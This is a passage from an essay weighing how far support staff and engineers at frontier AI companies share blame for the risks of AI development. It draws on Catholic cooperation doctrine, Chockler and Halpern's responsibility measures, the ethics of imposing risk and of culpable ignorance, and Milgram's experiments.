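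Catholic moral theologians call helping with another person's wrongdoing "cooperation in evil", and for centuries they have graded how responsible it makes the helper. Catholic Treasury's *What Is the Difference Between Formal and Material Cooperation in Evil?* (2026) lists typical cases, including a nurse who assists with a procedure she finds morally troubling, a taxpayer, and a shopkeeper who knows a buyer will misuse her goods.

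Theologians first ask whether a person who helps a wrongdoer shares the wrongful intention. If she does, her cooperation is formal, and no reason can justify it, however slight her help. Otherwise it is material. Material cooperation is immediate when she takes part in the wrongful act itself, like a nurse who carries out part of a wrongful operation. Most theologians treat immediate cooperation almost as strictly as formal cooperation. Material cooperation is mediate when she supplies or prepares something that the wrongdoer uses. Mediate cooperation can be proximate, like preparing the patient for that operation, or remote, like keeping the hospital's accounts.

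Mediate material cooperation may be permissible if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and she has a proportionate reason for it. She needs a stronger reason if the wrong is worse or her help is closer to it. In this scheme, a hospital accountant may need no more reason than an ordinary wage, whereas the nurse who prepares the patient might need to be protecting her family from destitution. Many theologians also ask whether the wrongdoer could manage without the helper, and whether her example would give scandal, meaning lead others into wrongdoing.

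Fear for one's job has not always been accepted as an excuse for helping someone do wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a list of propositions that he considered too lax. One concerned a servant who knowingly helps his master get through a window to violate a young woman, by letting him climb on his shoulders, carrying the ladder or opening the door. It held that the servant commits no mortal sin if he fears serious harm, such as ill-treatment, angry looks or dismissal. The servant had a supporting role, but his help was close to a grave wrong, and he knew what it was for.

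So far, the doctrine has been applied to AI mainly through rules about choosing partners. Catholic Charities USA's *AI Ethics Guide for Catholic Charities 2026* (2026) tells the charity's leaders to vet AI applications. It refers them to the US bishops' guidelines for Catholic health care for judging outside partners, and those guidelines contain principles for avoiding formal or material cooperation with immoral activities. A charity that buys software is in a different position from an employee who helps make it, but the charity's leaders could ask the same questions about intention and closeness.

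Other Catholic statements on AI cover many kinds of contributors without ranking their responsibility. Leo XIV wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it", a group that includes investors and customers as well as engineers, according to a summary that quotes the encyclical. A group of Catholic theologians backed Anthropic in a 2026 court case with a brief that drew on the just war tradition and Catholic social doctrine, according to an interview published by the Catholic University of America.

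Under this doctrine, whether an employee cooperates formally or materially depends on how the wrong is defined. Suppose an administrator believes in building powerful AI carefully, but her company builds it carelessly. If the wrong is the carelessness, she does not intend it and cooperates only materially. If building such systems is wrong however carefully people do it, she shares the wrongful intention and cooperates formally. An ordinary reason could justify her material cooperation, but nothing could justify formal cooperation, even though her work and beliefs are the same in both cases.

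### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, leave motives out altogether. They are computer scientists, and they wanted to measure how critical each cause is to an outcome. Starting from what actually happened, they count the fewest other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on this act. If that number is k, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

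and something that is not a cause at all gets zero. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have had to switch before one voter's choice could decide the election, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter in the majority is already decisive and gets 1. In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cat pushing a car that any two of them could move, Cat would have to stop before Ann's push became necessary, so Ann gets 1/2.

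This measure does not depend on the length of the causal chain. Suppose a reader saw a vacancy only on the editor's job board, applied, got the job, and solved a problem without which the company could not have built its model. If any one of these steps had been missing, there would have been no model, so for every step, including the listing, k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. The same would be true of a chain with fifty necessary steps.

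Chockler and Halpern account for uncertainty with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what she believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

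For a chain of necessary steps the calculation is simple. If a person thinks that the later steps will succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, each given that the ones before it succeeded, then

degree of blame = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

because her responsibility is 1 if they all succeed and 0 if any fails. With a probability of 0.9 at each step, blame is 0.59 after five steps, 0.35 after ten and 0.12 after twenty. That is why remote contributors usually seem less to blame. But ten steps at 0.99 each give 0.90, while two steps at 0.5 each give only 0.25. A long chain of routine steps can therefore leave more blame with the person at its start than a short chain of doubtful ones. Investigators looking back after a catastrophe would know that every step had succeeded, and would be tempted to judge the contributor as if she had known it too.

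The measure is less clear when someone else would have caused the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her degree of responsibility is 1. But Billy never misses, so it may be unreasonable to imagine that he throws and doesn't hit it. We would then have to imagine that he doesn't throw, which counts as one change and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. The colleague who could have run October's payroll is like Billy, and whether his readiness lowers the administrator's responsibility depends on which alternatives we are willing to consider.

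Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that other work has shown the measure matches, at least roughly, how people allocate responsibility. It isn't a complete theory of moral responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern don't present it as one. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done, which they deliberately leave out of the measure.

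### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

If contributions come in degrees, responsibility might be divided in proportion to them. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) proposes something similar for tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injuries. Courts usually hold a defendant liable for all of a loss or none of it, but Kaiserman thinks a defendant should be liable only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss.

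In one of Kaiserman's examples, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause an accident. He uses probabilities to measure how strongly each tended to produce the accident, supposing 0.9 for the drunkenness and 0.2 for the rain. Dividing each figure by their total, 1.1, attributes 82% of the causation to the drunkenness and 18% to the rain, so the driver would pay 82% of the loss.

Kaiserman argues that in criminal law there should be only one way to be guilty of a crime, which is to commit it. On this view, an accomplice would be guilty of contributing to a harm, whether or not the contribution went through somebody else's actions, though the size of the contribution would still matter.

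It makes sense to divide compensation among defendants because the loss has a definite size, and a victim who collected all of it from each defendant would be paid several times over. Blame isn't divided this way, since ten people planning a murder don't become less guilty when an eleventh joins them. Lepora and Goodin likewise argue that people who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility for it. An administrator at a company with 5,000 employees therefore can't work out how much she is to blame by dividing the blame for a catastrophe by 5,000. If she is only slightly to blame, it must be because of what she did and knew.

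The total of Chockler and Halpern's degrees varies, from 11/6 in the 11–0 vote to 6 in the 6–5 vote. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises them instead for depending only on the smallest group that could have changed the outcome. Suppose a company blocks a release if its head of safety and at least one of her two deputies object, and none of the three objects. The head and either deputy could have blocked it together, so each of the three gets 1/2. But only the head belongs to every group that could have blocked the release.

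The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players. Each person's share is the fraction of possible orders in which they would tip the decision if the three changed their minds one at a time. The head does so in four of the six orders and each deputy in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These shares compare people within one case better than the first measure does, but they always add up to one, so they can't show how much anyone is to blame. If a company hired more deputies with the same power to object, each deputy's share would fall, even though each would have stayed silent in the same way.

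Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish two things that are confused in talk of a person's share of the blame. One is the scope of her blameworthiness, or how much of what the group did she can be blamed for, and the other is its degree, or how much blame she deserves. They think scope grows when members of a group share intentions, influence one another and know what the others know, while degree is mostly under a person's own control. Someone in a close-knit company could therefore be blameworthy for much of what it does, but only to a small degree.

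### The three cases graded

To compare the methods, suppose that the company wrongly builds and releases a dangerous model. The payroll administrator, the tooling engineer and the job-board editor have all read the warnings, act freely and do not share the company's wrongful purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the badness of the wrong is 1 and each person's responsibility for their own act is 0.5. The chance that the company does this wrong is the same for all three, so the comparison leaves it out. Each person gets a grade for only one act (a month's payroll, a repair or a listing).

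The other inputs are also invented:

- The payroll's three safeguards (a colleague, an outside firm and the researchers' patience) would each hold nine times in ten, independently of the others. The administrator's work is needed only if all three fail, so its centrality is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.
- The engineer's repair has a 0.2 chance of saving a training run that the model needs. Half the time a colleague would have found the same fault, so the centrality is 0.1.
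- The editor's listing has a 0.01 chance of bringing in a researcher whose work the model needs. Half the time he would have applied anyway through the company's own website, so the centrality is 0.005.

Expected responsibility is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, with each available substitute counted as one more change. For the engineer it is 0.2 × (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 0.15. The last column gives the result if all three payroll safeguards would have worked, the repair saved a run that a colleague could also have saved, and an indispensable researcher heard of the job only through the editor's listing.

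| Person | Centrality | Blame by the four-factor formula | Type of cooperation | Expected responsibility beforehand | Responsibility afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll administrator | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Material, mediate, remote | 0.28 | 1/4 |
| Tooling engineer | 0.1 | 0.05 | Material, mediate, proximate | 0.15 | 1/2 |
| Job-board editor | 0.005 | 0.0025 | Material, mediate, remote | 0.0075 | 1 |

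The figures mean little in themselves, but the order in each column shows which factors affect each method's results. The engineer ranks first under the formula and needs the strongest reason under the Catholic doctrine, because his software runs the training. A theologian who considered the training run the wrongful act might call the engineer's cooperation immediate. The doctrine ranks the administrator and the editor equally.

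The administrator ranks last by the formula but first by expected responsibility. The formula uses the probability that her work will be needed, which three good safeguards reduce to one in a thousand. Expected responsibility uses 1/(k + 1), which depends on the number of safeguards but not on how likely they are to fail, so three of them reduce her responsibility only to about a quarter. Her work is also certain to happen, while most listings and many repairs lead to nothing.

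Neither treatment of replaceable helpers is fully convincing. If ten others would gladly have replaced Stewart's soldier who keeps watch during a rape, his centrality is almost zero. Since he need not share his comrades' purpose, the formula could assign him almost no blame, which can't be right. Counting each substitute as a change gives him 1/11, which is still far too low. Holding fixed that nobody else kept watch gives him 1, which is much closer to what most people would think. On that reading, the administrator's final figure rises from 1/4 to 1/2, because only the researchers' patience still counts in her favour. Centrality is a better guide to whether she should resign.

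The editor's responsibility depends on when one judges her. Beforehand, her job listing has little chance of mattering to the model. Afterwards, if it did matter, she has a higher degree of responsibility than either of the others, although she is the furthest from the research. The rise from 0.0075 to 1 is due entirely to luck, since she wrote the same listing either way.

A change in one person's wishes can also change the order of the table. Suppose the administrator wants the company to beat its rivals even if that means ignoring its own safety tests, and her shared purpose is 0.2. The formula adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, bringing her total to about twice the engineer's. A Catholic theologian would now call her cooperation formal and accept no excuse for it. Her degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure would stay the same, because she did the same payroll work.

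The comparison also changes if each person is judged on a year's work instead of a single act. If the administrator runs 12 payrolls, the engineer makes 20 repairs and the editor publishes 200 listings in a year, and each act is independent of the others, the chance that at least one act was needed is about 0.01 for the administrator, 0.88 for the engineer and 0.63 for the editor. A single listing is far less likely to be needed than a single repair, but the editor publishes so many that her chance over the year is fairly close to the engineer's.

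## What contributors know, intend and can foresee

The comparisons so far depend on the assumptions that the company commits a wrong and that its helpers have read the warnings, but either could be false. If the feared catastrophe never happens, it isn't obvious what the payroll administrator, the tooling engineer and the job-board editor would be complicit in. They may also not have known where their work could lead, or have been mistaken about it.

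### Risk as a wrong

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) imagines someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't go off and the man never finds out. He has suffered no harm, yet the player has wronged him, and a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent it. Many philosophers conclude that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

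It is hard to say which risks are covered by a right against being put at risk. Making toast carries a minute risk of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, but it doesn't violate the neighbour's rights. Limiting the right to risks above some threshold, perhaps 1 in 500,000, would leave out some acts that are plainly wrong. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, of which only one has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The sleeper's risk is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but pulling the trigger is still wrong.

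In a second counterexample, a man is getting rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each run a 1 in a million risk. Under the threshold, he may use the river but not the pond, although using the river has an almost two in three chance of harming somebody.

If Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is right, AI development as a whole exposes everyone alive to a risk not much smaller than the sleeper's 1 in 6, and 50,000 times the threshold of 1 in 500,000. A single contributor is more like the man at the river. Suppose her work raises the 10% chance by one part in a million. Each person's risk then grows by 1 in 10 million, well under the threshold, but across 8.2 billion people that comes to 820 expected deaths. The threshold would permit her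 work for the same bad reason that it permits what the man does at the river, which is that it applies only to each person's risk and ignores how many people are exposed.

The philosopher David McCarthy, whom Smith discusses, drops the threshold and holds that every imposed risk infringes a right. He thinks good enough reasons can justify the infringement, as when someone who suddenly falls ill takes a life-saving drug from another person's stockpile without asking. Smith objects that rights would carry very little weight if a wish for toast could outweigh them. Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that the right can be overridden only if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI, and whom nobody consulted, could reasonably say that AI development fails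 that condition.

Smith's own proposal separates how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A toaster would need some unusual fault to start a fatal fire, but nothing unusual has to happen for the loaded chamber to come up in Russian roulette. On this approach, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence matters as much as his percentage, because losing control of a superintelligence built without a plan would hardly be abnormal.

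If imposing the risk is itself the wrong, the company commits it whether or not the danger ever materialises, and its helpers are complicit in imposing that risk. If no harm occurs, they aren't complicit in any deaths and there are no injuries to compensate, but an engineer whose repair helped to build the system still contributed to the risk. He may never learn how large the risk was, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves little evidence of how likely it was.

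### The view that there is no wrong

Some people think the risk is too small to make AI development wrong. Quintin Pope, one of the best-known critics of the arguments for AI doom, put the chance of doom at about 1%, as a reader recalled in a comment on Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, on LessWrong. But *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and precautions. A company that took those precautions might not be wrong to continue developing AI.

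Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, wrote in September 2026 that he, like many computer scientists without formal ties to Silicon Valley, doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still calls the companies reckless in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He objects to one kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few safety checks that runs for days without supervision, and he expects such agents to do serious harm short of extinction. On his view there is still a principal wrong, but it is smaller and covers only part of what the companies do. An administrator who agrees with Newport about superintelligence can't conclude from that that her employer does no wrong.

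Other people accept the danger but weigh it against the benefits. A co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize has complained that the case for slowing AI down rests on questionable empirical assumptions. In the comments on Soares's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worked through an argument against delay whose premise he rejects. About 8% of the people now alive will die within ten years, and about half within thirty. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and who thinks advanced AI could greatly extend their lives, might refuse to slow down unless each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1%. Habryka answered that future people matter too, and that following this rule consistently would probably end in extinction within a century, since a 1% risk every year for 100 years adds up to a 63% chance.

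If the doubters or the optimists are right, the helpers aren't contributing to a wrong, but some of them could still be blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Michael Zimmerman and several other philosophers hold that blame depends on whether a person believes she is doing wrong. On this view, an administrator who thinks her company's gamble is monstrous but stays for the bonus would be to blame even if the danger were imaginary, just as someone who tries to poison another person but uses sugar by mistake would be. The view doesn't imply that everyone who believes the warnings is to blame, because a person can think something is dangerous without thinking it is wrong.

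### Intending, foreseeing, reckless, negligent

Suppose a driver delivers petrol to a farmer who is about to burn down a barn with a tramp asleep inside. If the driver wants the tramp dead, he intends the death. If he wants only his fee but knows the tramp will die, he foresees the death. If it occurs to him that someone may be sleeping in the barn and he delivers the petrol without checking, he is reckless. If it never occurs to him, although people often sleep there and a careful person would have thought of it, he is negligent. The American Model Penal Code ranks these states of mind in the same order, from most to least culpable.

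Hardly anyone at an AI company intends a catastrophe, and nobody foresees one with near certainty, as the second driver does. People who believe the warnings and carry on might be reckless, and people who have never considered them might be negligent. Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. A surgeon who runs a 10% risk of killing a patient isn't reckless if the patient would certainly die without the operation.

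Not intending harm is a weaker defence than it sounds. Smith imagines that the roulette player's toaster has broken, and that someone offers him a slice of toast if he will fire one of the 100,000 revolvers at the sleeper. The player only wants toast and doesn't wish to endanger anybody, but that hardly makes him any better. If Smith is right, not wanting anyone to get hurt does little to excuse an employee who knowingly takes part in an unjustified gamble. What she gains matters more, and earning a wage to support a family is a much better reason than wanting toast.

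### When ignorance excuses

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. Whether John is to blame seems to depend on whether he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might come of it, and what else he could have done. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse.

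Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a consequence to be blameworthy for it. Zimmerman has argued that the person must have believed that an event of just this kind could result. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a more general belief is enough, for instance that someone might get hurt. On Zimmerman's view, almost nobody could be blameworthy for an AI catastrophe, since nobody can say in advance what form it would take. Fischer and Tognazzini's view is more plausible, because a man who fires into a crowd is to blame for hitting someone even if he didn't know whom he would hit.

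A person also doesn't need *knowledge* to be to blame. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so he had no good grounds for thinking it was arsenic, but it was, and she dies. He is as much to blame as if he had known. Partly for this reason, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains, philosophers usually define ignorance as the lack of a true belief. So an employee who privately believes that the systems are dangerous can't excuse herself by pointing out that nobody really knows whether they are.

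She can't excuse herself by keeping the belief out of her mind, either. Some philosophers think blame requires a conscious belief at the moment of acting. Others object that people could then escape blame by never thinking about what they were doing, and that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food is still to blame. Coxon's question about researchers who put their heads down fits the second view better.

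Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant, but it is surprisingly hard to say who is. Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy have defended an argument that makes such people rare:

1. John didn't know what the button did, so he is to blame for the fall only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. People can't choose their beliefs at will, so he is to blame for not knowing only if an earlier act or omission of his led to it, such as throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act".
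3. He is to blame for the benighting act only if he was aware at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not being aware.
4. In the second case, the search has to go back to a still earlier act, and so on.

On this argument, blame has to begin with someone knowingly doing wrong. An administrator who skips every article about AI because she finds them dull has probably never done that, so she would have an excuse. That is hard to accept, and there are at least three ways to avoid it. The first is the view Wieland (2020) calls attributionism in *Ethics of ignorance*, which holds that ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. The second is based on what the person was capable of noticing. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that the regress depends on too narrow an idea of control. King (2017) suggests the third in *Tracing the Epistemic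 Condition*, which is to treat such cases as ordinary recklessness or negligence without looking for an earlier wrong.

A person's surroundings also affect how much they are to blame. Gunnar Björnsson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, thinks an ancient slaveholder was less to blame than a modern one, because showing proper moral concern was harder in a society that took slavery for granted. Working at an AI company makes such concern easier in one way and harder in another. Researchers there talk openly about catastrophe, which makes the danger easy to notice, but most of the colleagues an employee likes and respects have decided to stay.

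### The exchange under *A case for courage*

In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged people who fear AI to say so plainly. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went further in the comments, calling for moral stigma against everyone working in the AI industry, including its safety staff.

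Drake Thomas, who worked on making models more capable at Anthropic, thought this unhelpful. In his view, most employees fell somewhere between people of unremarkable character who tell themselves a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying their best. He accepted that particular acts, such as going back on a commitment, deserve condemnation. But he argued that merely taking the job usually broke no moral rule, because these people "don't think it has the harms to the world you think it does".

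Another commenter replied that ignorance of the consequences often doesn't cancel responsibility for them. Someone who works hard to elect a politician who turns out to be a disastrous sellout has some responsibility for cleaning up, as does someone whose employer turns out to have been swindling its customers. The commenter also gave legal examples, such as a manufacturer that is liable for a dangerous product even though it followed every safety procedure. These examples show that people can owe something afterwards, but they are poor examples of blame, since the law imposes that sort of liability without fault.

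Thomas then conceded that it was very reasonable to accuse people at the major AI companies of "something like negligence / willful ignorance", and that this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. He objected only to calling them evil. Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He added that people in AI, unlike most workers in harmful industries, had usually heard the arguments, and that their own chief executives had acknowledged the risk. Thomas agreed that failing to take such arguments seriously was a stain on someone's character, but thought most people would fail in the same way. Another reader pointed out that most people don't, because they don't work at AI companies. The reader had the stronger argument, because the fact that a failing is common is a poor excuse for someone whose work puts many other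 people at risk.

Thomas's defence of people who don't believe in the harm doesn't cover Thomas himself, because he saw a chance of around 25% that his work on capabilities was "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world". He continued because he thought that on balance it reduced the risk of extinction, so he was relying on a justification. If the work has a 75% chance of lowering the risk and a 25% chance of raising it, it lowers the risk on average only if the possible increase is less than three times the possible reduction. Whether Thomas was reckless depends on whether he had good grounds for thinking it was, which the 25% estimate alone doesn't settle. He also thought that working on capabilities at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world, so someone doing the same job at one of them couldn't use his argument.

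### How much a helper has to find out

In an online debate about Anthropic's governance, one participant argued that employees have a big obligation to investigate whether their company is working towards something terrible. He compared it with the obligation not to cause anyone's death, which doesn't require people to spend all their energy on eliminating every tiny chance of killing someone, but does require a real effort from those who are likely to affect the chances significantly. A researcher on the other side didn't accept that he had such an obligation. He recalled agreeing at 23 to work on a secret project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, knowing that it might distort his judgement, and still thought such risks were sometimes sensible.

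Thomas provides one example of due diligence. In 2025 he paid the state of Delaware $60 for a copy of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. He found a clause that may prevent the directors appointed by the company's independent trust from making some decisions alone, and he moderately lowered his estimate of the trust's power. He warned that people unfamiliar with corporate law, including himself, would probably be somewhat confused by the document. He has also listed the pressures on his own judgement, including his social circle and his stable, high-status job.

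A payroll administrator at an AI company has much less duty to investigate the dangers of its work than a pretraining researcher does. The value of investigating depends on how likely it is to change what someone does and how much that change would achieve. The researcher understands the evidence and could decline to start a training run. The administrator can't assess a safety evaluation, and the company could easily replace her. But she still has some duty to investigate. Reading one serious warning and one serious reply to it takes an evening, and someone who cared about the people at risk would probably do it.

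When an AI company's leaders publicly warn of the danger, the warning changes the position of an employee outside research more than a researcher's, because the researcher already knew. Until then she could reasonably treat talk of extinction as an outsider's exaggeration. Now it comes from people who know the technology well and have a commercial interest in playing the danger down, unless the warning is a kind of advertising. She also can no longer assume that senior staff must know the technology is safe, since Samuel Marks has said that they are more worried than less senior staff. The warning gives her a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is not proof. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls for companies and governments to act on the risks, while allowing that there is "some chance" that the sceptics are right.

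She may rely on experts about how large the danger is, as most people have to. It is less reasonable to rely on the same executives about whether taking the risk is justified, because they would be judging their own conduct. She should hear about that from somebody who has left or never joined.

The tooling engineer has less excuse for ignorance if he is an employee, since he can see which training runs his scheduler starts. If he maintains it as an open-source project, he may not know that the company uses it. The editor's readers rely on her to have looked into the employers she lists. If she hasn't, she is partly responsible for their ignorance as well as her own.

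Some contributors will investigate the danger and honestly conclude that it is negligible. If they are wrong, they will have contributed to something terrible, but they would not be blameworthy for the mistake under either Zimmerman's argument or attributionism, provided they were willing to be persuaded. On Rudy's approach, their blameworthiness would depend on whether they could have been expected to see what they missed.

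## Support staff

Any employer needs payroll, catering and cleaning. A payroll administrator at a frontier AI company checks the same tax codes as one at a hospital, and she could move from one job to the other with a few days' training. She can therefore argue that she sells an ordinary service, unrelated to AI, to a buyer that happens to be an AI company. The tooling engineer can't easily use this defence.

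Lobbyists and recruiters also move between industries, but the defence that they provide an ordinary service is weaker for them, because they use general skills to produce specific results. If a lobbyist persuades a senator to drop a licensing rule for AI models, the change helps AI companies but is of no use to a hospital. Whether a service is ordinary therefore depends on what the company gains from it, which job titles don't reliably show.

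### Upkeep and reach

Some support work, such as payroll, catering, cleaning and building maintenance, keeps the company running as it is. Other support work, such as fundraising, recruitment, marketing, lobbying and legal defence, expands what the company can do by bringing in money, researchers, customers or legal freedom that it didn't have before. The distinction isn't sharp, since a growing company also needs a bigger payroll, but the payroll grows because the company has hired people whom recruiters found.

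In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argued that the US government could easily stop a race towards superintelligence if this were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue the technology and they need machines costing tens of billions of dollars. His argument was about governments, but it also helps to sort support jobs by identifying what an AI company would struggle to replace. The company can always find another caterer, but it can't buy the machines without investors or carry on if the government decides to stop it.

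A finance analyst can contribute much more to an AI model than a payroll administrator, even if their job titles sound equally remote from it. If a training run costs $2 billion and her figures persuade a hesitant investor to put in $500 million that nobody else would have supplied, she has secured a quarter of its funding. But the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies compete for limited computing power, talent and investment, so she may only be drawing money away from another company. Similarly, a recruiter who hires a physicist from a university adds a researcher to the industry, whereas one who hires from a rival mostly moves a researcher between companies.

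Lobbying is probably the support job closest to the danger, because the law is one of the few things that can stop a company that wants to go ahead. A lobbyist who defeats a rule against releasing models that fail safety tests removes an obstacle to the release itself, while the engineer who maintained the scheduler was further from that decision. But a lobbyist might also work in favor of such a rule. 80,000 Hours thinks that governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but warns that these companies are helping to write the policies that will govern them and their competitors.

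The complicity of lawyers is harder to judge. Defending the company over something it has already done can't contribute to that act, and courts work badly unless both sides have lawyers. But if winning the case leaves the company free to do the same thing again, the lawyer may contribute to that. A lawyer who advises the company before a release on how to avoid paying for any harm that follows is more directly involved, because the advice may decide whether the release goes ahead.

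Human resources departments do both routine upkeep and work that influences whether employees stay or speak out, and the two are easy to confuse. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Somebody presumably sent out these agreements with the other leaving papers as routine administration, but doing so discouraged people who knew the company well from warning anyone about it. Similarly, sending out salaries is upkeep, but designing share awards that reward people for staying longer may keep a worried researcher at the company for another two years.

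### The claim that most jobs speed up AI

The 80,000 Hours guide to working at frontier AI companies says that the "overwhelming majority of roles" there seem likely to speed up progress towards highly powerful, general AI. Researchers and engineers do this directly. Others, including staff in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations, do it indirectly by promoting products, attracting investors or "just generally making the company more successful". Faster progress leaves less time to reduce the risks. The guide recommends avoiding these indirect roles unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about it being a force for good.

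The first version of the 80,000 Hours guide, from June 2023, named only marketing, commercialisation and fundraising as non-technical jobs that were somewhat likely to be harmful. The August 2024 version, still online in September 2026, adds human resources and operations. The guide draws on three surveys of people the charity considers experts, so its warning is an informed judgement, not a measurement of how much any job speeds up AI development.

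It is hard to dispute that support staff help a company that is trying to build powerful AI, because paying its employees can hardly slow it down. But this doesn't show how much each role helps. Listing human resources beside fundraising can make their effects seem similar, when one more willing payroll administrator may add almost nothing to the company's output, while one more good fundraiser may add a great deal.

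Whether support work raises or lowers the risk can also depend on the employer or the task. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company might reduce the risk by moving faster, if it kept less cautious projects out of the field. Its fundraisers would then deserve much more credit than its caterers, for the same reason that they would otherwise deserve more blame. The charity also guesses that operations jobs that help a safety team work with the rest of the company are often beneficial. It thinks that protecting powerful systems from theft is good however responsible the company is overall, but that this isn't true of working in its communications department.

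### Milgram's subsidiary task

Support staff often feel that other people are responsible for whatever the company does wrong. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested people in a comparable position. *Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) describes his standard experiment, in which two people came to a laboratory at Yale University. One believed the study was about memory and became the "teacher". The other was an actor who became the "learner", and the experimenter strapped him into a chair in another room with an electrode on his wrist.

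The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for each mistake, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. The learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150 and screamed at 285. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Of the 40 teachers in the standard version, 25 went on to 450 volts.

In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, the subject only ran the word test, while an actor posing as another volunteer pressed the shock switches. Of the 40 subjects, 37 (92.5%) continued to the end, compared with 62.5% when subjects pressed the switches themselves. Those who continued in the variation excused themselves by saying that the man at the switch was responsible. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram called this the more common dilemma in everyday life, and thought that people in the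 middle of a chain of actions easily overlook their own responsibility.

The result also stands out against Milgram's other experiments. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of his 23 conditions, with 740 subjects. In the 20 besides this one, 41% of subjects went to 450 volts. After adjusting for other differences between the conditions, the study found that being a step removed from the switch multiplied the odds of continuing to the end by about nine.

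That estimate comes from a single group of 40 people. Unlike subjects in the standard group, each also had a companion who kept pressing the switches without objecting. In another condition, the subject pressed the switches himself while two actors urged him to go on, and 29 of 40 reached the end. Having a compliant companion may therefore explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

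Researchers have since raised serious doubts about Milgram's evidence. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, that the interviews afterwards pushed subjects to explain their behaviour as obedience, and that the film teachers show to students played down the people who resisted. Gina Perry and three colleagues reanalysed unpublished data and concluded that some subjects found the set-up convincing, others did not, and both groups acted accordingly. PsyPost reports that, in recordings, most of the obedient subjects justified continuing by saying they believed the learner wasn't really being harmed.

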